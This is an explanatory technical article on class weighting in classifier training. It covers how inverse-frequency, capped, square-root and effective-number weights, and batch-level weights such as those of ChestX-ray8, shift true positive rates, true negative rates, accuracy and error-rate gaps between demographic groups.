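# Weighting the training loss by label frequency and its effect on error-rate gaps between groups

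## Rare labels, groups and the error rates to compare

Class weighting is a way to train a classifier when one label is much rarer than another. It weights each training example's loss in inverse proportion to how common the example's label is, so a hundred ill patients can carry as much total weight as nine hundred healthy ones. People mostly use it to help the classifier find more of the rare cases. How the weights affect the distribution of errors between groups of people, such as women and men, is a separate question.

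### Why a rare label counts for little

A classifier takes an example, such as a patient's record or a photograph, and returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the example is in the positive class. The positive class is usually the rare one, such as tumours or fraudulent payments. The prediction is positive if the score is at or above a threshold, 0.5 by default, and negative otherwise. The base rate is the share of positives in the data.

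Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. The common choice is cross-entropy, which equals −log(p) for a positive example with score p and −log(1−p) for a negative one. Unweighted training minimises the plain average of this loss over all examples. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022) write that average as a sum with one part for each class, which shows how much each class contributes to the loss.

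Suppose a classifier has learned nothing and gives a score of 0.5 to each of 1,000 examples, 100 of which are positive. The loss on every example is 0.69. If all the scores drop to 0.1, and the classifier still can't tell which examples are positive, the loss on each negative falls to 0.11 and the loss on each positive rises to 2.30. The average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.33 because there are nine negatives for every positive. This is a large improvement in the quantity that training minimises, but the classifier now finds no positives at a threshold of 0.5.

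In practice, networks often learn the majority class first. Francazi and colleagues trained a network on data with 60 majority examples for each minority one, and at first it classified the majority class correctly and got none of the minority right. The early steps mainly reduce the loss on the larger class, and the network learns the smaller class only once little of that loss remains. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, found a similar pattern on most of 30 imbalanced datasets. Within three passes over the data, the networks classified at least 99% of the majority examples correctly, while their accuracy on the minority class fell to 0% before it recovered. One exception was a dataset with about 110 majority examples per minority example, where the network learned both classes equally fast, apparently because the two hardly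 overlap. Rarity seems to hurt accuracy most when the classes are hard to tell apart and the rare examples are few in absolute number.

Most neural networks train at each step on the average loss over a minibatch, a small random sample of the dataset, rather than over the whole dataset. Google's *Datasets*, a page of the company's machine-learning course, gives the example of 200 sunflowers and 2 roses. With minibatches of 20, about four in five contain no rose, so the network learns nothing about roses from those steps. When a few rare examples do appear, they are a poor sample of their class, so the direction they push the parameters varies considerably between batches, as Francazi and colleagues also found.

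### Rates from a confusion table

Suppose training is over and someone tests the classifier on 1,000 new examples with a base rate of 10%. A confusion table sets the predictions against the true labels (the numbers here are invented):

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually positive | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Actually negative | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives that the classifier predicts positive, here 60/100 = 60%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of actual negatives that it predicts negative, here 855/900 = 95%. Some papers use the complements, the false negative rate (40%) and the false positive rate (5%), and medical papers call TPR sensitivity and TNR specificity. As the threshold falls, TPR can only rise or stay the same, and TNR can only fall or stay the same.

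Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, here (60 + 855)/1,000 = 91.5%. It equals the average of TPR and TNR weighted by class size, 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 95%. Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the two, 77.5%.

A classifier that always predicts negative has 90% accuracy on the same examples, only 1.5 points below the one in the table, although its TPR is 0% and its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. Google gives an example with 100 tumours, 9 of them malignant, in which a model that detects only one malignant tumour has 91% accuracy, the same as a rule that calls every tumour benign. At a base rate of 1%, always predicting negative gives 99% accuracy. At a 10% base rate, a one-point loss in TNR cancels a nine-point gain in TPR, so class weights can lower accuracy even when they do what their user wanted.

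### The same table, split by group

The 1,000 people belong to two groups, with 580 in group A and 420 in group B. The totals stay the same.

| | Positives found | TPR | Negatives cleared | TNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 52 of 80 | 65% | 465 of 500 | 93% | 89.1% |
| Group B | 8 of 20 | 40% | 390 of 400 | 97.5% | 94.8% |

The classifier is more accurate on group B than on group A, but it detects 40% of positive members in B, against 65% in A. B's accuracy is high because few of its members are positive (4.8%, against 13.8% in A), so the classifier's tendency to predict negative lowers its accuracy there only slightly. When base rates differ, accuracy is a poor guide to which group the classifier fails.

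The TPR gap is the difference between the groups' true positive rates, here 25 points, and the TNR gap is the difference between their true negative rates, here 4.5 points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the usual names for having no gap. A classifier satisfies equal opportunity if its TPR is the same in both groups. It satisfies equalized odds if both TPR and TNR are the same or, more generally, if the prediction is independent of the group given the true label. In that paper, the positive class was the desirable outcome, such as repaying a loan. When the positive class is an illness, equal opportunity means that people who have the illness are equally likely to be detected in both groups.

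Papers report the gaps in several forms. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses the absolute difference in TPR. *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning* (Subramanian, Rahimi and colleagues, 2021) averages the TPR and TNR differences into one figure, which would be just under 15 points here. A single figure is useful for ranking methods, but it can stay the same while one gap shrinks and the other grows. Absolute differences also don't show which group is favoured.

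Demographic parity requires a classifier to predict positive for the same share of each group, regardless of the true labels. The classifier above fails this test because it predicts positive for 15% of group A and 4.3% of group B. A perfect classifier would also fail, since it would predict positive for 13.8% and 4.8%. Hardt and colleagues raised this objection, and it is a good reason to prefer TPR and TNR wherever the labels are trustworthy.

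A zero gap doesn't prove that a classifier is good. A rule that always predicts negative has a TPR of 0% and a TNR of 100% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds perfectly. A reported gap should therefore appear with the two rates it compares. Overall accuracy also doesn't show changes in how errors are distributed between groups. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, trained classifiers on 3,000 simulated datasets with and without weights that depend on both group and label. In one set-up, where the minority group had the higher base rate, the weights raised that group's false negative rate by about 6 points under logistic regression, while overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 points. The simulations used clean labels and a single threshold, so the sizes may not carry over to real data, but in any dataset a change in a small class has little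 effect on an average taken mostly over a large one.

Worst-group accuracy is another measure, used in research on classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as the background of a photograph. It is the lowest accuracy over all cells, where a cell is one combination of group and class, such as the positives of group B. This literature uses "group" for what is here a cell; *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) defines a group as a "class-attribute combination". In a task with two labels, accuracy on the positives of group B is the share of them that the classifier predicts positive, which is B's TPR, and accuracy on the negatives of group B is B's TNR. With two groups, worst-group accuracy is therefore the smallest of four rates, the TPRs and TNRs of both groups. In the example it is 40%, the TPR of group B. With three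 or more labels, the cells still have accuracies, but they no longer correspond to a TPR and a TNR.

Average accuracy can be far higher than accuracy on the worst cell. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and measured 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst cell. A change can also look like an improvement by the TPR gap but not by worst-group accuracy. If group A's TPR fell from 65% to 40% and nothing else changed, the gap would vanish but worst-group accuracy would stay at 40%.

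Cells also connect the rates to the loss, and so to weighting. For the positives of one group, cross-entropy reduces to the average of −log(p), where p is the model's score for the positive label. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) treats this average as an approximation to −log(TPR), so lowering the loss on a cell should tend to raise the matching rate. The approximation is loose because a positive scored 0.51 and one scored 0.99 count equally towards TPR, while their losses are 0.67 and 0.01.

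### Three kinds of weighting with one name

CelebA is a convenient dataset for telling the methods apart. Idrissi and colleagues give these counts for its training images:

| | Blond | Not blond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 22,880 | 71,629 | 94,509 |
| Men | 1,387 | 66,874 | 68,261 |
| Total | 24,267 | 138,503 | 162,770 |

This table shows several imbalances, and *Change is Hard* (2023) names each one. Blond hair is rarer than other hair, which is class imbalance. There are fewer men than women, which is attribute imbalance (here, group imbalance). Hair colour is also correlated with sex in these photographs, where 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, and a network can exploit that correlation.

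Class weighting makes up for the rarity of a label and ignores the group. Group weighting makes up for the size of a group and ignores the label. Cell weighting uses both, in its simplest form by giving every cell the same total weight. The next table works out the share of the total weight that each cell receives in CelebA:

| Cell | Unweighted | Class weighting | Group weighting | Cell weighting |
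|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 14.1% | 47.1% | 12.1% | 25% |
| Blond men | 0.9% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 25% |
| Other women | 44.0% | 25.9% | 37.9% | 25% |
| Other men | 41.1% | 24.1% | 49.0% | 25% |

Group weighting barely increases the share of the total weight given to blond men, the smallest cell, and class weighting still leaves them with under 3%. Only cell weighting gives them a large share. Someone who reads that "reweighting" helped the worst-off cell and then applies class weights could be using a quite different method.

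Papers use "reweighting", or its variant "reweighing", for all of these. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) use it to mean class weighting, whose classical justification is that it optimises balanced accuracy with unlimited data. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues, 2025) trains networks to outline the heart in scans, with weights inverse to group size. Its training set had 15 Black and 4,221 White subjects, so a Black subject counted about 281 times as much as a White one. The paper cites Kamiran and Calders for the method, but the weights that Ionescu and colleagues take from Kamiran and Calders also depend on the label. *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models* (2023) uses "reweigh" to mean splitting each minibatch by group and combining the groups' losses, with equal weight as one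 option. Idrissi and colleagues use the word for balancing classes and for balancing cells, and they change how often training draws an example, not how much its loss counts. It is safer to identify a method by which counts go into the weight than by its name.

Class weights use only the label counts and are not designed to address a gap between the sexes. In CelebA, they multiply the weights of blond women and blond men by the same factor, so the total weight on blond women stays at 16.5 times the total on blond men. But because most of the blond people are women, the share of the total weight on women rises from 58% to 73%.

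The effect on the error rates is harder to predict. In the invented example, the classifier missed 28 positives in group A and 12 in group B. If class weighting lets it find 8 more in each group, A's TPR rises to 75% and B's to 80%, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 5 and B now has the higher rate. If it finds 16 more in A and 2 more in B, the rates rise to 85% and 50%, and the gap grows to 35 points. Published conclusions also differ. Subramanian and colleagues warn that methods for class imbalance can make unfairness worse, while Idrissi and colleagues recommend class balancing as a strong baseline for worst-group accuracy when nobody has recorded the groups. The question is why weights that depend only on the label change the gap between groups, and what determines whether it grows or shrinks.

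## Computing the weights from the whole dataset or from each minibatch

Class weights can use label counts from the whole training set, taken once before training, or from each minibatch during training. The two methods nearly agree when batches are large, but when batches are small and a label is rare, the minibatch method gives the rare class far less weight than its formula appears to.

### Weights from the whole training set

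Let n be the number of training examples, K the number of classes and n_y the number of examples with label y. Full class weighting multiplies the loss of each example with label y by

w_y = n / (K × n_y)

With 100 positives and 900 negatives, each positive gets a weight of 1,000/(2 × 100) = 5 and each negative gets 1,000/(2 × 900) ≈ 0.56, so each class has a total weight of 500. The ratio of the two weights sets the balance between the classes. It equals the number of negatives per positive, which is 9 here, 99 at a base rate of 1%, and 999 at 0.1%.

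Weights this large often work badly. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, noted that earlier work on large datasets with many rare classes had found poor performance with inverse-frequency weights and had switched to the inverse square root. A recent comparison points the same way. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, trained the same network with several weighting rules on CIFAR-100-LT, a set of small photographs in 100 classes whose sizes fall steadily from the largest class to the smallest. These are the test accuracies, averaged over three runs:

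| Largest class : smallest | Unweighted | Inverse frequency | Inverse square root | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 1 | 45.51% | 47.66% | 47.85% | 48.11% |
| 100 : 1 | 41.62% | 38.19% | 42.45% | 43.34% |
| 200 : 1 | 36.78% | 25.25% | 35.69% | 39.05% |

Full weighting raised accuracy slightly at a class imbalance of 50 to 1 but lowered it by more than 11 points at 200 to 1. The test set has equal numbers of each class, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and the drop can't be explained by a measure that favours common classes. The 200 to 1 case is extreme, because the smallest class has only two or three training images. Full weights may do much less harm in a binary task with a thousand positives.

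There are three common ways to soften the weights. The simplest is to raise them to a power a between 0 and 1, which makes each weight proportional to 1/n_y^a. A power of 0 gives no weighting, 1 gives full weighting and 0.5 gives the inverse square root. *Multimodal Temporal Modeling for Continuous Group Emotion Recognition in Multi-party Dialogues* (Iwata, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) used 0.5 to train a model that rates the mood of three-person conversations second by second. On the scale for how energetic a group is, the neutral rating took up 88.8% of the training time and the highest rating 1.4%. Full weights would count a second with the highest rating 63 times as much as a neutral one, and the square root reduces this to 8.

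A cap is cruder. It leaves moderate weights alone and stops the ratio at a chosen maximum, such as 20.

The third method, from Cui and colleagues, starts from the idea that examples of one class overlap, so each new one adds less than the last. Suppose a class contains N distinct prototypes, and the examples collected so far cover E of them on average. The next example duplicates something already covered with probability E/N, and otherwise adds 1. Starting from one example and repeating this step gives the effective number of samples:

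E_n = (1 − β^n) / (1 − β), where β = (N − 1)/N

Each class gets a weight proportional to 1/E_n. When β = 0, every class counts as a single prototype and all weights are equal. As β approaches 1, examples no longer overlap, E_n approaches n, and the weights become proportional to inverse frequency. Because N is unknown for each class, Cui and colleagues tune a single β for the whole dataset.

The next table compares the rules on two invented datasets. Each entry is the weight of a positive divided by the weight of a negative.

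| Rule | 100 positives, 900 negatives | 1,000 positives, 99,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse frequency | 9 | 99 |
| Power of 0.5 | 3 | 9.9 |
| Inverse frequency, capped at 20 | 9 | 20 |
| Effective number, β = 0.999 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Effective number, β = 0.9999 | 8.6 | 10.5 |

With β = 0.999, the second dataset gets almost no weighting even though its positives are ten times as rare. This β implies at most 1,000 prototypes per class, and 1,000 positives already cover most of them. The effective number depends on absolute counts as well as the base rate, so a value of β copied from another dataset can produce quite different weights.

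### The scale of the weights

Multiplying all the weights by the same constant changes the size of the loss but not the balance between classes. With plain gradient descent, halving the loss halves each step, which has the same effect as halving the learning rate. The smaller loss also gives any penalty on the size of the parameters more relative influence. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients, largely cancel a constant factor in the loss itself.

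The "balanced" option in the Python library scikit-learn uses the formula n/(K × n_y), which gives an average weight of 1 per training example. Cui and colleagues instead scale the weights to add up to the number of classes, and Iwata and colleagues do the same by setting the mean over classes to 1. For 100 positives and 900 negatives with full weighting, their scaling gives weights of 1.8 and 0.2. The ratio is still 9, but the average weight per example is only 0.36, so the gradients are almost two thirds smaller than with scikit-learn's scale. If two weighting rules are compared at the same learning rate, some of the difference in results may therefore come from the step size.

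PyTorch's general cross-entropy loss averages over a minibatch by dividing the weighted sum by the sum of the weights in the batch, while its binary version, which takes a separate weight for positives, divides by the number of entries. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the loss on a steady scale. But when the rare positive class is missing from a batch, every weight is the same and cancels out, so the negatives count as much as they would without weighting.

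### The batch-level weights of ChestX-ray8

*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) is a well-known example of computing the weights from each batch. It introduced a dataset of 108,948 chest X-rays from 32,717 patients. Each image has eight labels, one per disease, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Most of the labels are 0, since 84,312 of the images show none of the eight diseases, and the networks had trouble learning the positives. Wang, Peng and colleagues therefore counted the positive labels P and the negative labels N in each batch, then multiplied the loss on every positive by (P+N)/P and the loss on every negative by (P+N)/N.

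For a batch with 2 positives and 18 negatives, the factors are 20/2 = 10 and 20/18 = 1.11. The two positives have a total weight of 2 × 10 = 20, and the 18 negatives also have a total weight of 18 × 1.11 = 20. This holds for any batch that contains both classes. Dividing the sum of the losses on the positives by P gives their mean, and the same goes for the negatives, so

(P+N)/P × (sum of losses on positives) + (P+N)/N × (sum of losses on negatives)
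= (P+N) × (mean loss on positives + mean loss on negatives)

The batch-level loss is therefore the batch size (or the number of labels, if each image has several) times the sum of the two class means. If a program already computes a mean loss per class, adding the two means gives the same loss up to scale.

Wang, Peng and colleagues compared this loss with unweighted cross-entropy on a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, where 0.5 is guessing. The diseases are in order of rarity here:

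| Disease | Images | AUC, unweighted | AUC, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 1,010 | 0.7262 | 0.8141 |
| Pneumonia | 1,062 | 0.5164 | 0.6333 |
| Nodule | 1,971 | 0.6545 | 0.7164 |
| Pneumothorax | 2,793 | 0.7665 | 0.7891 |
| Atelectasis | 5,789 | 0.7064 | 0.7069 |
| Mass | 6,046 | 0.5530 | 0.5609 |
| Effusion | 6,331 | 0.7351 | 0.7362 |
| Infiltration | 10,317 | 0.6084 | 0.6128 |

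All eight AUCs rose, and those for the four rarest diseases rose by far the most. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and raising every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged, so the network must have become better at ranking the images. However, the paper gives only one figure per disease and doesn't report how much it varied over repeated runs. The labels also came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and only 66% of its pneumonia labels were right when the team checked them against human annotations. The table is good evidence that the weights helped this network in 2017, but weaker evidence of how much they would help another one.

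The factors are still in use. Kim, Jung and Lee (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Thoracic Disease Localization via Disease Masks*, used them with batches of 32. Statheros, Wang and Klein (2025), in *CLARiTy*, used them with batches of 1,024 to train a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, to find and locate 14 conditions in chest X-rays. *CLARiTy* also tested a multi-label loss without the factors. The average AUC on validation images was 0.841 without them and 0.836 with them, while a score for locating disease was slightly better with them (0.391 against 0.382). Each result comes from one training run, so neither difference is strong evidence for or against the factors, but there is no sign of the large gains of 2017.

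### Counting over all diseases or for each one

In *ChestX-ray8*, P and N are totals over all the labels in the batch, so every disease gets the same two factors. Gündel, Grbic and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to recognize Abnormalities in Chest X-Rays with Location-Aware Dense Networks*, computed these totals separately for each disease within each batch. The two methods can produce very different weights even though their formulas look the same.

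The whole collection has 35,319 positive labels out of 871,584, or about 4%. In a batch with the same mix, each positive gets about 24 times the weight of a negative, whatever the disease. Pneumonia has about 102 negatives per positive, so its positives get less than a quarter of the total weight of its negatives. Infiltration has fewer than 10 negatives per positive, so its positives get about two and a half times the total weight of its negatives. Pooled counts therefore correct the average imbalance, but they give positives too little weight for the rarest diseases and too much for the most common.

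Counting per disease balances each disease separately, but only if the batch contains at least one positive for it. A disease with a base rate of 1% is absent from many batches of 80. Pooled counts rarely have this problem, because nearly a quarter of the images show some disease, so a batch of that size almost certainly includes a positive.

### Batches without a positive

If a batch has no positives, the factor (P+N)/P divides by zero, and the program has to skip the positive term, while the negatives still contribute in full. Later batches don't make up for this, because a batch with positives gives them only the same total weight as the negatives. Over training, the positive class falls short of balance by the share of batches that had no positives.

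At a base rate of 1%, a random batch of size B contains at least one positive with probability 1 − 0.99^B, which is 15% for a batch of 16. To balance the classes, a positive must weigh 99 times as much as a negative on average. But the positive class receives weight in only 15% of the batches, so a positive weighs about 0.15 × 99, or 15, times as much. With batches of 128, 72% contain a positive, and a positive weighs about 72 times as much as a negative on average.

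| Batch size | Batches with a positive | Average weight of a positive relative to a negative |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7% | 8 |
| 16 | 15% | 15 |
| 32 | 27.5% | 27 |
| 128 | 72% | 72 |
| 512 | 99.4% | 98 |
| Dataset-level weights | | 99 |

The batch size also limits the factor (P+N)/P, which is largest when the batch has one positive and then equals the batch size. With batches of 16, no positive can have a factor above 16, so a ratio of 99 is impossible. Gündel and colleagues, who used batches of 128, seem to have had both effects in mind when they remarked that larger batches are more likely to contain every class and also increase the scale of the weights.

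The batch size, which people usually choose to fit the computer's memory, also sets the strength of the weighting. Reducing it from 128 to 16 cuts the relative weight of the positives by almost a factor of five without changing the loss function, so the weighting should change TPR and TNR less.

A weaker ratio isn't always harmful, and it could even improve results, given how badly full inverse-frequency weights did on CIFAR-100-LT. But it is better to choose a ratio of 15 deliberately, by raising the weights to a power or capping them, than to let it depend on the batch size that fits in GPU memory.

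Dataset-level weights can cause nearly the same problem if the library divides by the sum of the weights in each batch. With a weight of 99 for positives and 1 for negatives, a lone positive in a batch of 16 gets 99/114 = 87% of the total weight. In the 85% of batches that have no positives, the negatives get all of it. Averaged over batches, a positive again counts only about 15 times as much as a negative (about 65 times with batches of 128). Dividing by the number of examples in the batch instead keeps each positive's factor at 99, whatever else is in the batch.

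Gradient accumulation makes the problem worse. When a large batch doesn't fit in memory, the program processes it in parts, adds up the gradients and updates the parameters once at the end. Wang, Peng and colleagues did this, keeping the part size times the number of parts at 80. If the program counts labels separately in each part, the weights depend on the part size. Splitting a batch of 128 into 16 parts of 8 lowers the average relative weight of positives from 72 to about 8. The same happens when several processors each compute the weights from their own share of a batch. Counting the labels over the full batch before computing any loss avoids this, as does using fixed weights.

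### Noise from one step to the next

Even when positives are present, batch-level weights change from step to step. With a base rate of 1% and batches of 128, 28% of batches have no positive, 36% have one, 23% have two and 13% have more. Each positive is weighted by 128 if it is the only one in the batch, 64 if there are two and 43 if there are three. The same X-ray can therefore count three times as much in one pass over the data as in the next, depending on which images share its batch. A lone positive supplies half of the total weight in its step, even if it is mislabelled.

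Fixed weights are noisy in another way. Each positive has the same factor, so a batch with three positives gives their class three times the total weight that a batch with one does. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) derives two sets of weights that correct a batch to a chosen mix of labels, one from the actual counts in the batch and one from the counts expected on average. If the chosen mix is half positives and half negatives, each weight in the first set is half the corresponding ChestX-ray8 factor, and the second set is the dataset-level formula. Weights from actual counts are valid only if every class is certain to appear in every batch. Weights from expected counts don't need that condition, but the loss estimate may vary more between batches.

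The condition fails for a rare label in small random batches. This is a good reason to prefer the dataset-level formula despite its noise, because noise partly averages out over many steps, while an error in the average persists however long training lasts.

Wang, Tong and colleagues observed the effect of missing classes in a related method, which computes a weight for each class in a batch from its current loss, aiming to make the average loss equal across classes. They point out that common classes appear in almost every batch and rare ones only occasionally, so rare classes have less influence over training as a whole, even if their weights are right whenever they appear. To correct this, they multiply each class's weight by the number of batches it has appeared in, raised to a negative power. On CIFAR-100-LT with a class imbalance of 100 to 1, accuracy was 41.6% without weights, 46.7%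 with the batch weights alone, 45.4% with the correction alone and 47.9% with both.

The correction therefore added 1.2 points to the batch weights. Those weights depend on losses and not on label counts, so the size of the gain may differ for ChestX-ray8's factors, but the same arithmetic applies. If positives appear in 15% of batches, dividing their factor by 0.15 restores the average ratio of 99. But a lone positive in a batch of 16 would then have a factor of about 108, which is close to its fixed weight. For very rare labels, the corrected batch-level method therefore weights positives almost the same as the dataset-level method.

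### Drawing balanced batches instead

Class-balanced sampling changes how often each class appears and leaves the loss unweighted. For each place in a minibatch, the program picks a class uniformly at random, then picks a random example of that class. An example with label y is drawn with probability 1/(K × n_y), compared with 1/n under ordinary sampling. The ratio of these probabilities is n/(K × n_y), which is the dataset-level weight, so sampling and weighting produce the same loss and gradient on average.

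When two classes are sampled with equal probability, a batch of 16 has eight positives on average, and only one batch in 65,536 has none. The gradient for the positive class is then an average over several examples, rather than one example multiplied by a very large weight. Le Folgoc and colleagues sampled batches this way to train a network that classifies lung nodules as benign or malignant.

Balanced sampling repeats examples from the rare class. With 1,000 positives and 99,000 negatives, 100,000 balanced draws show each positive about 50 times and miss about 60% of the negatives. A later pass will include many of the missing negatives, but it will also repeat the positives. Cui and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer weights, since duplicates slow training and can lead a network to overfit. Weighting doesn't fully avoid overfitting, because a large weight on an example also increases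 the pressure to memorise it. Discarding most of the negatives also balances the classes and makes training faster, but it loses information.

Sampling and dataset-level weights should not both correct the same imbalance in full. *CovidAID* (Mangal, Kalia and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, with 115 COVID images among 5,323. For each class, it weighted positives by N/(N+P) and negatives by P/(N+P), where P and N are the numbers of positives and negatives in the whole training set. These weights have the same ratio as ChestX-ray8's factors but are smaller, and for COVID they make a positive count about 45 times as much as a negative. Each batch also contained normal, bacterial, viral and COVID images in the ratio 5:5:5:1, which reduced the number of negatives per COVID image from 45 to 15. Together, the weights and the sampling give the COVID images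 three times the total weight of all other images.

Iwata and colleagues also combined their square-root weights with sampling in inverse proportion to class frequency. If the sampling alone balances the classes, adding the weights makes the rare ratings count more than the common ones. This may be desirable when missing a rare case has serious consequences, but it should be deliberate. Batch-level weights avoid this problem, because in a batch with equal numbers of positives and negatives, both of ChestX-ray8's factors are 2 and only change the scale of the loss.

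### Pseudocode and a rule for choosing

For a binary task, computing the weights from the whole dataset takes a few lines of code before training and one change to the loss. `a` is the power, and `cap` is the largest ratio allowed.

```
# once, from the training labels
n     = n_pos + n_neg
ratio = min((n_neg / n_pos) ** a, cap)
w_neg = n / (ratio * n_pos + n_neg)     # average weight is 1
w_pos = ratio * w_neg

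# at every step
total = 0
for x, y in batch:
    w = w_pos if y == 1 else w_neg
    total = total + w * cross_entropy(model(x), y)
loss = total / len(batch)               # not the sum of the weights
```

The batch-level version replaces the second part:

```
loss = 0
for c in classes_present(batch):
    loss = loss + mean_cross_entropy(model, examples of class c in batch)
```

Dataset-level weights are the safer default because their average strength doesn't depend on the batch size. Whether batch-level weights are adequate depends on the expected number of rare examples per count, which is the base rate of the rarest class multiplied by the number of examples over which the program counts labels. If this number is 3 or more, fewer than 5% of batches lack the class, and the two methods have nearly the same average effect. At a base rate of 1%, that takes batches of about 300. If the number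 is below 1, most steps contain few or no examples of the rare class under either method, and class-balanced sampling or a larger batch is likely to give steadier training.

With more than two classes or several diseases, the calculation applies to each class or disease separately. Batches of 1,024 are ample for a disease with a base rate of 1%, but at 0.1% about 36% of them would contain no positive examples.

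## How the weights move true positive rate, true negative rate and accuracy

Class weights raise the score of every example. With enough data and a model flexible enough to learn the true probabilities, the size of the increase depends only on the ratio of the weights. Weighting then changes the predictions in the same way as lowering the threshold, so TPR rises, TNR falls, and accuracy usually falls too.

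### Why weighting acts like a lower threshold

Take all the examples that look identical to the classifier, and suppose that a share q of them are positive. If they get the score p, their average weighted loss is

−w₁ × q × log(p) − w₀ × (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

where w₁ is the weight of a positive and w₀ the weight of a negative. The loss is lowest where its slope in p is zero, which happens when

p / (1 − p) = (w₁/w₀) × q / (1 − q)

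With equal weights, p equals q, so the best score is the true probability. Otherwise the weights multiply the odds by w₁/w₀. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, turns this into an addition:

log-odds of p = log-odds of q + log(w₁/w₀)

The added term is the same for every example. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, derive the same result for any number of classes. The best score for a class is its true probability times its weight, divided by the sum of those products over all classes.

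With a base rate of 10% and full inverse-frequency weights, w₁/w₀ is 9. A true probability of 1% then becomes a score of 8%, 10% becomes 50%, and 50% becomes 90%. The order of the examples doesn't change, so AUC stays the same.

A weighted score reaches 0.5 when the true probability reaches w₀/(w₀ + w₁). For full weights, this value equals the base rate, so they act like lowering the threshold from 0.5 to the base rate. Weaker weights lower it less. At a 10% base rate, the full ratio is 9, and using its square root, 3, gives a threshold of 0.25. Batch-level weights that fall short of full balance also leave the threshold above the base rate.

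Changing the threshold can also undo the weights. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) states that a classifier trained at one ratio of positives to negatives, r, and used at another, r′, should have a threshold of r/(r + r′). Full weights have the effect of training at a ratio of r = 1, and a 10% base rate means r′ = 1/9, so the threshold should be 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9. A weighted classifier with a threshold of 0.9 makes the same predictions as an unweighted one with a threshold of 0.5.

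### A worked example

Suppose the classifier sees one measurement, such as the level of a protein in the blood. The measurement is normally distributed with mean 0 among negatives and mean 2 among positives, and its standard deviation is 1 in both classes. The base rate is 10%.

The classifier predicts positive above some cut-off on the measurement. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) gives the cut-off that produces the fewest errors for two normal classes of equal spread. It lies (σ²/2μ) × log((1 − π)/π) above the midpoint between the two means, where σ is the standard deviation, μ is half the distance between the means and π is the base rate. Here σ, μ and the midpoint are all 1, so the unweighted cut-off is 1 + ½ log 9 = 2.10. Weighting positives 9 times as heavily as negatives cancels the second term and moves the cut-off to 1.

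| Weight ratio | Equivalent threshold | Cut-off | TPR | TNR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unweighted) | 0.5 | 2.10 | 46% | 98% | 93% | 72% |
| 3 (square root) | 0.25 | 1.55 | 67% | 94% | 91% | 81% |
| 9 (full) | 0.1 | 1.00 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 27 | 0.036 | 0.45 | 94% | 67% | 70% | 81% |

Among 1,000 people, a model trained with full weights correctly flags 84 of the 100 positives instead of 46, but false positives rise from 16 to 143. Accuracy drops by 9 points, to below the 90% achieved by always predicting negative. Only 37% of the people flagged are positive, compared with 74% before.

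As the weights grow, each additional true positive comes with more false positives. Raising the weight ratio from 1 to 3 adds 21 true positives and 39 false positives. Raising it from 3 to 9 adds another 17 true positives and 88 false positives.

Balanced accuracy peaks at full weights even if the measurement isn't normally distributed. Predicting positive for some value of the measurement adds that value's share of the positives to TPR and subtracts its share of the negatives from TNR. Their sum is therefore highest when the classifier predicts positive for the values that make up a larger share of the positives than of the negatives. By Bayes' rule, those are the values at which the true probability of a positive exceeds the base rate. *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* proves that some simple methods, such as choosing a threshold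 from the data and applying it to a suitable probability estimate, approach the best possible balanced accuracy as the data grow.

The same trade-off appears in real data. *QAMQOR*, a paper on a dataset for recognising engagement in robot-assisted autism therapy, compares five kinds of model with and without class balancing. On the two-class task, always predicting the majority class gives about 70% accuracy. Balancing lowered the accuracy of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, from 73.3% to 65.7% and raised its balanced accuracy from 55.1% to 60.9%. For logistic regression, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 58.4% and balanced accuracy rose from 51.9% to 58.0%. Accuracy also fell and balanced accuracy rose for the other three models.

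### What the clinical studies measured

Doctors often use a predicted probability directly, for example to decide whether to operate, so they need predictions that are calibrated, meaning that they agree with observed frequencies. Full weights make the predictions miscalibrated. At a 10% base rate, only 10% of patients with a score of 50% are ill.

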